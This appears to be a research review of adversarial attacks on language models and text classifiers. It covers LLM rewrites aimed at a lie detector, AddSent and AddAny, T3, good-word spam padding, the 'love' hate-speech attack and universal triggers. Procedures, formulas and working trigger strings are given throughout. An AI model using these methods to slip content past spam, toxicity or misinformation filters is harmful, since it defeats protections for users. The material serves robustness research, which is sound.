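A large language model can use feedback without special training if an attacker puts the results of earlier attempts in its prompt. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) attacks misinformation detectors this way, tracking failed attempts in the prompt. It screens the rewrites with similarity thresholds based on human judgments. The annotators' instructions defined two texts as equivalent if they shared a fundamental idea, whatever their level of detail. This standard is lenient for factual claims, because a single detail can determine whether a claim is true.

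Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and a language model the same rewriting task. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The rewrites targeted a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive. The stories came from Hippocorpus, for which some people wrote about a recent event in their lives and others were asked to invent a story from a short summary of such an event. The invented stories count as deceptive.

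The classifier correctly labelled 78% of the stories in its test set. Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each attacker received one story and had to rewrite it so that the classifier reversed its label. The rewrite had to keep the story's meaning, be in natural and grammatical English, and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, the attacker saw the new label and the classifier's confidence in it. The task ended when the label changed or after ten attempts.

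The human attackers were 330 people recruited online. Llama 3.3, the most effective of three language models the team tried, also made 330 attacks. Pfründer and colleagues excluded 37 people who had failed attention checks and 52 of Llama's attacks in which a rewrite was too short. They removed another 70 human attacks after a check on meaning, which left 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

| Attacker | Lies labelled truthful | Truths labelled deceptive | Accuracy afterwards | AUC afterwards |
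|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 48% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 46% | 0.77 |

AUC here is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen truth a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The classifier's AUC was 0.86 on its full test set, but the attacked stories were all ones that it had labelled correctly and confidently. Every truth among them must have scored above every lie, so on these stories the AUC fell from 1.

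Human rewrites lowered the classifier's AUC more than Llama's did, but accuracy was about the same after both kinds of attack. Llama's rewrites reduced the classifier's confidence that a lie was deceptive by about 59 points on average, enough to put most lies just on the truthful side of the 50% cut-off. Scores for the true stories hardly changed, so most of them still ranked as more truthful than the lies. A stricter cut-off for calling a story truthful could therefore undo some of Llama's success, but it would help much less against the human rewrites, which had mixed lies and truths together in the ranking.

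People also seemed to change their approach to suit the goal. Psychologists expect accounts of real events to contain more sensory and contextual detail, and fewer words about thinking, than invented ones. On a measure based on these features, people's rewrites scored as slightly more truthful than the originals when they were disguising lies, and clearly less truthful when they were disguising truths. One participant described making a story more general by removing details such as the food. Llama's rewrites scored as more truthful than the originals in both cases.

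Pfründer and colleagues infer that Llama lacks a usable model of how deceptive writing differs from truthful writing. They suggest this may be partly because it was trained to be honest. A simpler explanation is that this classifier associates Llama's polished style with truth. Whatever the goal, Llama's rewrites used longer words and more adjectives than the originals, and a simple program could tell the two apart with essentially perfect accuracy.

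The experiment targeted only one classifier, which does not detect lies in general. When Pfründer and colleagues tested it on hotel reviews, opinions, stated intentions and trial testimony, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 59%. Much of what it learned must therefore be specific to Hippocorpus, and the attackers may have exploited those patterns instead of real signs of lying.

### Did the stories keep their meaning?

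Another 349 people each read ten stories paired with three-sentence summaries, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each story "follows realistically from the summary". The original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15.

Pfründer and colleagues responded by removing the lowest-rated human rewrites one at a time until the remaining ones no longer differed strongly from the originals. They removed 70, or 23.9% of the human attacks. They removed none of Llama's rewrites, because their average rating was not significantly different from the originals'.

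The 23.9% is the share of human rewrites excluded to bring their average rating up, not the share that lost the meaning. No individual story had to reach a minimum rating, and Llama's worst rewrites stayed in because its average was already high. If all 70 excluded rewrites count as failures, people succeeded in 117 of 293 attacks, or 40%, instead of about 52%. Llama succeeded in 150 of 278, or 54%.

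The rating is also an imperfect measure of meaning. Llama's rewrites scored slightly higher than the originals, even though no rewrite can preserve a story's meaning better than the story itself. The difference is small enough to be chance, but raters asked whether a story follows "realistically" may well give fluent writing higher scores. The raters compared each rewrite with a summary instead of the original story, so they could not notice when a rewrite dropped a detail that the summary did not mention.

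Pfründer and colleagues print two rewrites that illustrate the problem. In the original, the writer picks up a niece at about 9am, and they abandon their diets over waffles. The human version keeps the time and the diets but is clumsy, with a lower-case "i" and a stray capital. Llama's version is smooth but omits both details and adds a closing remark about creating "lasting memories". A rater with only a short summary could easily prefer Llama's version, although the human one is more faithful. The lower scores for people are evidence of a difference, but some of it may be a difference in writing quality.

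### How much does the aim matter?

Some of Llama's success did not depend on the classifier's feedback. In a control experiment, Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning deception or a classifier, and 35.4% of the lies then passed as truths. When they instructed Llama to fool the classifier, its first attempts succeeded on 53.8% of the lies, 18.4 percentage points more. Paraphrasing alone could therefore account for about two thirds of the first-attempt effect. Truths almost never changed label under either instruction.

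The control allowed one attempt instead of ten, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed to the final 90.6%. An attacker who made ten plain paraphrases of each story and kept the best might also have fooled the classifier most of the time.

Aiming rewrites at a classifier had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment on the same collection. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite lies so that they would fool a simple word-counting classifier. The prompt gave the ten word stems that mattered most to the classifier, such as "ago" and "recent", and the classifier's current estimate for the story. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% on the unaltered stories to 51% after the attack, but was 63% when GPT-4o aimed its rewrites at human readers instead. Both sets of rewrites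 scored about as well as the original lies on the summary question (3.85 and 3.83, against 3.89), so aiming at the classifier did not visibly reduce how much meaning was kept on this measure.

### Labels that readers cannot check

Validity is easy to test on film reviews, because readers can tell from the words alone whether a review is negative. But readers can't tell from the text alone whether a story is a lie, because that depends on what happened to the person who wrote it. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to rate unaltered Hippocorpus stories from 0 (completely deceptive) to 10 (completely truthful), truths averaged 6.00 and lies 6.13, and the AUC was 0.51, almost exactly chance.

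In the earlier notation, h(x) is then little more accurate than chance, so the condition h(x') = h(x) is almost no evidence of whether an attack is valid. The correct label has to come from the record of how the story was written. That label applies to the rewrite only if the rewrite makes the same claims, so the attack's validity has to be established entirely by a check on meaning.

A rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing the label people give it, and the reverse also happens. SCPN's paraphrase of the "moody, heartbreaking" review lost much of the meaning but probably kept its label. In the lie experiments, Kleinberg and colleagues had people judge stories by how detailed they were, which is a better guide to truth than intuition. Original lies scored lower than truths (6.23 against 6.73). After GPT-4o rewrote the lies to impress readers who look for detail, the lies scored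 6.93 and the truths 6.87. Other readers found these rewrites about as faithful to their summaries as the original lies.

Added detail can also change which label is correct. In one example from the same study, GPT-4-turbo added "a serene lake, which shimmered under the moonlight" to an invented story about a trip to a log cabin. That story was false with or without the lake. But adding an invented lake to a true story makes it partly untrue, so the classifier may be right to change its label. A summary that never mentions a lake would not expose the addition. The 52.2% of truths that people passed off as lies are therefore harder to interpret than the 52.7% of lies that they passed off as truths.

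Detectors of machine-written text are a similar case because their labels depend on who wrote the text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) gives each paraphrased sample the same label as its original.

News and factual claims pose the same difficulty, which helps to explain why the five readers in the 2018 study misjudged 30% of even the unaltered articles. Some later studies therefore compare the content directly. For *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), an expert compared 30 news articles with versions that a language model had rewritten in a positive, negative or neutral tone. All the facts were intact in every neutral version but in only 70% of the negative ones, the lowest share, mostly because the model had altered quotations. Each group had only ten articles, so the percentages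 are very imprecise, but the comparison could reveal changed facts that labels would not.

People who compare a text directly with its rewrite can still disagree about whether the meaning changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers saw scientific claims beside their rewrites, with the changed words highlighted. They found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of judgments, but one researcher reported a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. They did not all judge the same claims, which may explain some of the difference. The rest must come from different standards for what counts as a change in meaning.

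## Can an appended sentence mislead a model without misleading a reader?

A concatenation attack keeps every word of the original text, so it avoids much of the disagreement about whether a rewritten text still means the same thing. But the added sentence must not give readers a reason to change their answer. Jia and Liang designed their attack on reading comprehension to meet this condition, then tested it on people.

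### How AddSent builds a sentence

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Alter the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
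2. Invent an answer. The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types, each of which has a fixed fake answer. The correct answer here counts only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for proper nouns is "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 handwritten rules convert questions into statements. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
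4. Have people repair and vet it. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three more workers remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If it finds no word to change, or no version survives the vetting, it leaves the paragraph unchanged.

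Altering the question keeps the attack valid, since a statement about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had fooled one model and found a changed name in 75, an antonym in 33 and a changed number or date in 17. A reader could have taken only one of the 100 as an answer to the original question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which is too close in meaning to change the question.

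### Three variants

AddOneSent adds one of the approved versions at random. It never consults the model, so every model gets the same sentence.

AddAny ignores grammar and searches for any ten words that make the model fail. It starts with ten random common words. For each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the model's expected F1. Expected F1 is the average F1 of the model's possible answers, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "John Elway", a probability of 70% and a wrong answer, "Jeff Dean", 30%. The expected F1 is 0.7, because the wrong answer scores 0. A word that changes the probabilities to 60% and 40% lowers the expected F1 to 0.6, so expected F1 measures the search's progress even before the model's answer changes.

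The search stops when the model's most probable answer has no words in common with the correct one, or after six passes over the ten positions. It can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probabilities. AddCommon works the same way but does not add the question's words to the common words it tries.

Jia and Liang tested these methods on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They ran all four methods on the four models they had used while developing the attack, and the two sentence-based ones on twelve more models. The table gives average F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

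| Added text | Four models | Sixteen models | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

AddAny was by far the most damaging, but the effect of its word strings depended heavily on the model they were built for. The strings that cut BiDAF Ensemble's F1 to 2.7 left two models of another design at about 50. AddSent's sentences worked almost as well on models they had not been chosen for, which suggests that they exploit a weakness the models share.

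That weakness seems to be a preference for sentences that resemble the question. BiDAF Ensemble answered correctly under AddSent more often when the original paragraph also resembled the question. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions, perhaps because AddSent always changes at least one word, which may leave a short question with little in common with the original.

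### What readers did with the same paragraphs

Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying words from the paragraph, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. Readers' F1 fell by 13.1 points under AddSent, partly because AddSent scores the worst of up to five versions. On AddOneSent, the fairer test, readers lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost about 29.

When a model answered correctly on the original paragraph but incorrectly on the altered one, its wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for readers. If these shares apply to the points lost under AddSent, the added sentence directly accounts for about 43 of the 44 points that the four models lost, but fewer than 4 of the 13 that readers lost. These estimates are rough, but the one for readers is close to the 3.4 points they lost under AddOneSent.

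The readers had help from other people, who had already removed the sentences that conflicted with the correct answer, so the result shows how readers cope with vetted sentences and not with the program's raw output. They also had a specific question to answer, and Jia and Liang did not ask them whether anything in the paragraph seemed odd. At least one added sentence must have seemed odd to them, "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

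Jia and Liang didn't test AddAny's gibberish on human readers. They explain that the search needs too many queries to run against people, which is true, but they could have shown people the strings it found for the models. Instead they checked 100 of the strings themselves and found none that contradicted the correct answer. Ten jumbled words at the end of a paragraph probably wouldn't mislead many readers, but the study has no human score to compare with its lowest average F1, 6.7 across the four models.

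### Retraining, and moving the sentence

Jia and Liang tried to repair one of the models, BiDAF Single, by adding altered paragraphs to its training data. They used the raw sentences from the first three steps, because paying people to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. The retraining appeared to work, since F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 and F1 on ordinary paragraphs fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

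Jia and Liang then tried a variant, AddSentMod, which put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this variant, barely better than the 34.3 it scored without retraining. They concluded that it had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

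AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so this experiment can't show which change mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested each change separately on a stronger model. They also built a more varied training set by placing the added sentence at a random position and drawing the fake answer at random from SQuAD answers of the same type. The table gives the model's F1 after each kind of training.

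| Training data | No added sentence | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random position | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the added sentence made almost no difference to the model trained only on SQuAD. After training on AddSent, moving the sentence to the start lowered the model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. Most of its apparent robustness therefore depended on the added sentence being where it was during training. When Wang and Bansal trained the model on sentences that always came first, it did worse with the sentence at the end, scoring 60.2 compared with 79.8 at the start.

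The varied training set removed both shortcuts, and the model scored about the same wherever the sentence was placed. Wang and Bansal raised its AddSent score a little further, to 78.9, by also marking words that had a synonym or antonym in the question or paragraph. Only a third of the remaining errors came from the added sentence. In most of the others, the model had also been wrong about the original paragraph. Some of the added sentences were malformed and did answer the question, so a few of these errors may be faults in the test.

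Another defence is to keep the added sentence away from the model that answers the question. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) describes a system that picks the one sentence most likely to contain the answer and passes only that sentence to the model. The system beat the previous best F1 on both AddSent and AddOneSent by about 11 points.

### T3: optimising the added sentence

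AddSent's rules work only on questions, and they don't let an attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that does, and it also works on sentiment classifiers.

T3 starts with a seed sentence and alters it until the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Words can't change gradually, so T3 converts the seed into a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers, and converts them back into words. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild sentences, does both conversions.

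The autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, which records how the words depend on each other. In "Donald Trump ended the series", the root of the tree is "ended", "series" depends on "ended", and "the" depends on "series". The encoder combines information from the outermost words up to the root. The decoder starts at the root and works outwards, generating a word for each position. Since the tree stays the same, the new sentence tends to keep the seed's grammatical structure. The tree also made the attack much stronger. T3 cut BiDAF's F1 from 70.6 to 17.6 with the tree, but the score fell only to 57.5 with an ordinary word-by-word autoencoder.

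If z is the list of numbers for the seed, T3 looks for a change z* that minimises

‖z*‖ + c × f(z + z*)

The first term measures the size of the change, so T3 prefers sentences close to the seed. The second measures how far the attack is from success, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. For a sentiment classifier,

f = max(ℓ − Z_t, −κ)

where Z_t is the classifier's score for the label the attacker wants and ℓ is its highest score for any other label. If the attacker wants five stars, and the classifier scores one star at 6 and five stars at 2, then f is 4. The label changes when f drops below zero. Once the attacker's label leads by κ, a bigger lead earns nothing more. For question answering, T3 applies the same formula to the start and end of the answer.

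The program finds z* by gradient descent, which requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can build sentences against one model and use them on another. Sentences built this way cut the F1 of a second BERT model from 88.6 to 36.4.

One version, T3(Sent), adjusts the numbers at the root, which represent the whole sentence. The other, T3(Word), adjusts the numbers for each word separately, which makes the attack stronger but the sentences worse.

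For question answering, T3 makes a seed sentence from the question, alters it, and adds it to the end of the paragraph. In one example, the question was "Who ended the series in 1989?" and the correct answer was Jonathan Powell. T3 changed the seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" to "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model answered "Donald Trump".

For reviews, T3 can use any sentence as the seed, and it puts the altered copy at the start. One reviewer called a place awful and wrote that they "kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around". T3 added a copy of that sentence with "donkeys" changed to "chickens", and the classifier's rating went from the most negative to the most positive.

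T3(Word) reduced BERT's accuracy on reviews from 70.3% to 0.7%, and T3(Sent) reduced it to 36.3%. In question answering, T3(Word) cut BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2 when the program could choose the wording of the fake answer, and to 47.3 when the attacker had fixed it in advance. With T3(Word), BERT returned exactly the answer the attacker wanted for 43.4% of questions.

The choice of seed mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues started from a random sentence instead of the question, BERT's F1 fell only to 74.4, which fits the earlier evidence that models favor sentences that resemble the question. Position mattered less, with BERT's F1 at about 36 when the sentence was at either end of the paragraph and 43 when it was in the middle.

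### Did T3 barely affect readers?

Wang and colleagues recruited 533 crowdworkers, of whom 505 labelled reviews or answered questions. Each task used 100 original and 100 altered texts. The researchers took a majority vote on each text.

| Task | Original | T3(Sent) | T3(Word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Question answering (F1) | 91.0 | 81.8 | 82.9 |

T3 describes human performance as "barely affected" and puts the drop at around 10% for both tasks. That is generous, especially for sentiment. Readers misjudged 5% of the original reviews and 18% of the altered ones, so their error rate more than tripled. With only 100 reviews of each kind, the 13-point drop in accuracy could be off by about nine points in either direction, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The models' performance fell far more than the readers' did, so T3 still shows a real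 difference between them.

Wang and colleagues also say T3 compares well with AddSent, under which readers lost about 14%. But AddSent's figure takes the worst of several versions, while T3's readers judged one altered text at a time. AddOneSent is a closer match, and readers lost only 3.4 points under it, compared with 8 or 9 under T3 in question answering. The samples are too small to show that T3 misleads people more, but the results don't support the claim that it misleads them less.

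In question answering, most of the readers' wrong answers did not match T3's fake answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the drop in readers' F1 to tied votes, which they had broken at random. When they broke every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one, F1 under T3(Word) rose from 82.9 to 89.2, only about two points below the score for the original paragraphs.

This shows that ties matter, but it doesn't rule out that the added sentence misled readers. Wang and colleagues don't report a score for the original paragraphs under the same generous rule, which could only have raised that score. The attack can also cause ties, if the added sentence confuses enough readers to split the vote. They also suggest that readers did worse because the altered paragraphs were longer, but these had only about 12 extra tokens (words or parts of words), which seems too few to explain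 much.

Wang and colleagues report no similar analysis for sentiment, where the fall was larger. One possible explanation is that T3 sometimes changed the correct label. In question answering, T3 rejects an added sentence if it shares words with the sentence that contains the correct answer. This check is crude because two sentences can contradict each other in different words, but they describe no check for reviews. The optimisation also pushes the added sentence towards whatever the classifier associates with the opposite opinion. If some of the added sentences did express that opinion, readers had good reason to change their label.

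Wang and colleagues also say that people notice the altered texts much less than models do, but they did not ask readers whether they had noticed anything. The other 28 workers only chose the better of T3's two versions. T3(Sent) won about two thirds of these comparisons, so its text was better than T3(Word)'s but not necessarily good. One of T3(Word)'s sentences was "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump." Yet readers were about equally accurate with both versions, so poor grammar does not seem to have been the main cause of their errors.

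### Where later models stand

Some later models score as well on these test sets as the crowdworkers of 2017. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports F1 scores for BERT-base of 65.7 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddOneSent. DeBERTa-large, a bigger and newer model, scored 86.5 and 89.1, compared with 79.5 and 89.2 for the crowdworkers. A special form of training raised its scores by about a point.

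Scores from different papers may not be comparable, however. TensorFlow's *squad_adversarial* page lists 3,560 items for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, and AddOneSent adds one sentence to each, so it can't have produced 1,787 altered paragraphs. The released files probably include the 1,000 originals. Jia and Liang scored each question by the model's worst answer, and a researcher who averages over every item instead will get a higher score. This difference may help explain why the T3 study reports an F1 of only 52.6 for BERT under AddSent.

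Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report newer figures for ELECTRA-base, a model about the size of BERT-base. Its answers exactly matched the correct ones for 85.5% of questions on SQuAD and 68.9% on AddSent. After training on a mixture that included AddSent examples, it reached 90.7% and 89.9%, almost closing the gap.

The retrained model may be less robust than it appears. It trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 released, so it may have seen one version of a question in training and another in the test. One training mixture also contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly as many as in the development set from which Jia and Liang took their 1,000 questions. If these are the same questions, the model had already seen the answers, which would also explain why its score on ordinary questions rose. The 68.9%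 figure from before this training is more reliable.

Large language models have also lost accuracy to added sentences. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), sentences made by Wang and Bansal's method lowered the F1 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 83.6 to 66.8 on more than 9,000 SQuAD questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored substantially lower on adversarial questions, which included Jia and Liang's, than on ordinary SQuAD. The same models showed no such gap on deliberately difficult paraphrase-detection examples.

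Longer additions can mislead a model that handles one added sentence well. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 250 questions that require combining several facts. Two plausible fake paragraphs lowered its F1 from 87.1 to 79.9, and four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) finds that newer reasoning models still make mistakes when irrelevant material surrounds a question.

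The harm an added sentence does still seems to depend on its relevance to the question. *EXCISE* (2026) tested models on medical questions that each contained a distracting sentence. Blocking that sentence changed the model's answer in 31% to 42% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% for an ordinary sentence from the same case. The researchers then added a distracting sentence from a different question, one that shared no important words with the answer options. Blocking this sentence changed the answer in 10% to 14% of cases, only slightly more than blocking an ordinary sentence.

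## How do a few unrelated words change a classifier's verdict, and how do they read?

In question answering, an added sentence does the most harm when it resembles the question. But when a classifier labels a whole text, every word can count towards the label, so adding unrelated words can change the label. Spammers were already exploiting this in the mid-2000s.

### Good words in spam

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied spammers who pad their messages with words typical of legitimate email. The most popular filter at the time was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight:

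weight = log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

A word's weight is the natural logarithm of how often it appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. If "Viagra" is 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate email, its weight is about 4.6. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate email has a weight of about −2.3, so two such words cancel out one "Viagra", whether or not they fit with the rest of the message.

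Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled to train a naive Bayes spam filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but learns them differently. They estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers already used them. The most common English words helped, but each message needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better, and so did words found by sending test messages to the filter.

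| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing word frequencies, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found with test messages | 59 (3,083 messages) | 20 (4,262 messages) |
| Best words found with test messages | 29 (61,982 messages) | 9 (68,987 messages) |

The top row is a best case for the attacker, because an attacker without feedback would not know which list to use. With the list from Reuters news articles, the attack took 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that random and common words were ineffective against naive Bayes in the study. That is fair for those two kinds of list, but choosing words by comparing their frequencies did work, and it also required no access to the filter.

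To find good words with test messages, the attacker changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message that only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to this message in turn, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. The maximum entropy filter gave some words very large negative weights, which made it more vulnerable to this attack than naive Bayes, although it missed 31% less spam in normal use.

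Adding words found by sending test messages to the filters cut the amount of spam they blocked by 63% to more than 99%. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the padded messages used to evaluate the retrained filters apparently drew on the same word lists as the training messages, so the filters had learned to discount known words. A spammer could look for new ones, and Lowd and Meek only hope that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

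They did not show the padded messages to readers. An advertisement followed by 100 unrelated words is still plainly an advertisement, so validity is probably high. Naturalness is more doubtful, although they point out that a spammer could hide the words in plausible paragraphs copied from the web.

### Harmless words in hateful posts

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried a similar attack on seven hate-speech classifiers. They added 10 to 50 random words to the end of each hateful post. In one version, the words came from a list of the 1,000 most common in a large collection of books. In the other, they were common words from the harmless posts in the classifier's training data, which an attacker would have to obtain or guess.

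The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines the share of hateful posts the classifier catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct. The retraining column lists the score against common words first, then the score against words from harmless posts.

| Classifier | No added words | Common words | Words from harmless posts | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
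| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.68, 0.69 |
| Character-based, personal attacks on Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68, 0.67 |
| Word-based with three labels, tweets | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.44, 0.30 |

Retraining on padded posts restored almost all of the LSTM's score. The attack barely affected the three-label classifier to begin with. Most of that classifier's training data had the third label, for posts that are offensive but not hateful. Everyday words are a poor sign of offensive speech, so adding them did little to move a post into that class.

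The attack in the title adds only the word "love", but it also removes all the spaces from the original text. "It's stupid and wrong" becomes something like "It'sstupidandwrong love", which a word-based classifier receives as one unknown word followed by "love". This lowered the F1 of all five word-based classifiers to 0.01 or less, but so did removing the spaces without adding "love". The two character-based classifiers scored 0.54 and 0.56 without spaces, and 0.52 and 0.55 when "love" was also added, so the well-known result is mostly evidence about the effect of removing spaces. The full attack also worked on Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity detector, lowering its scores for nine abusive sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37, but Gröndahl and colleagues did not test "love" alone on it.

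They also state that none of their tests involved human subjects. They assume that readers can see where the added words begin and can, with some effort, read a sentence without spaces. Both assumptions are plausible as far as validity goes. The tweets averaged about 20 words, so the added text was often longer than the tweet, and few readers would take the result for ordinary writing.

There is also a good argument that the correct label survives, since a post is hateful if it contains something hateful, however much harmless text surrounds it. Gröndahl and colleagues say that hatefulness depends on the presence of hateful material, whereas classifiers go by prevalence, meaning which class the whole text resembles more. Adding an insult to a friendly post makes it abusive, and adding more friendly words does not undo that. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that a detector should look for hateful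 material and ignore the rest.

### One trigger for every text

A universal trigger is a fixed string of words that changes a model's output when added to almost any input. The AddAny search built a new string for each question, but an attacker can find a universal trigger once and share it with people who have no access to the model.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, find triggers with a search that uses the model's gradient. To make a classifier label positive reviews as negative, the search works as follows:

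1. Put a neutral string such as "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews.
2. Calculate the loss for the label "negative", which is high when the classifier gives that label a low probability.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model.
4. Use this gradient to estimate what would happen to the loss if each word in the vocabulary replaced the current one.
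5. Try the most promising replacements on the batch, keep the best, and repeat with more reviews until the trigger stops improving.

The estimate in step 4 is

(e′ − e) · g

where e is the current word's embedding, e′ is the candidate's and g is the average gradient over the batch. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e = (1, 0), e′ = (0, 1) and g = (0.5, −2). The estimate is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5, so the candidate should lower the loss by about 2.5. This is much quicker than running the model on every possible word, but it is only an approximation, which is why step 5 checks the best candidates.

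The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten on positive reviews.

Wallace and colleagues barred a list of sentiment words from these triggers, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could change its real sentiment. They did not test the altered reviews on readers, but "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no clear opinion, so most people would probably ignore it and judge the original review.

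The effect on natural language inference was even larger. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis in SNLI, a large inference dataset, cut three models' accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.5%. One of the three models had not been used in the search for trigger words. The best trigger for contradiction examples lowered one model's accuracy only from 86% to 73%.

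### Triggers that look like phrases

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is clearly not normal English. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, therefore searched for triggers among the outputs of a phrase generator, which is trained to turn a list of random numbers into a short piece of text that resembles real sentences. The search uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers instead of choosing words directly. It also keeps the numbers within a fixed distance of their starting point, because the generator produces poor text when they move too far.

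They ran the search from 256 starting points and picked the trigger with the lowest value of

accuracy + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss

GPT-2 is a language model, and its loss is low for text it predicts well, so the formula favors triggers that both lower the classifier's accuracy and read fluently. Lower scores are better. A trigger that leaves accuracy at 0.20 with a GPT-2 loss of 6 scores 0.50, while one that leaves accuracy at 0.10 with a loss of 9 scores 0.55.

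The table compares these triggers with ones made by the earlier method. Without a trigger, the classifier correctly classified 89.0% of positive reviews and 82.6% of negative ones.

| Reviews | Earlier method | Accuracy | Natural trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | drown soggy timeout | 18.9% | but neither the | 43.0% |
| Positive | collapses soggy timeout energy energy freshness intellect genitals | 15.5% | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 27.0% |
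| Negative | vividly riveting soar | 9.1% | combined energy efficiency | 20.0% |
| Negative | sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls | 2.9% | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.6% |

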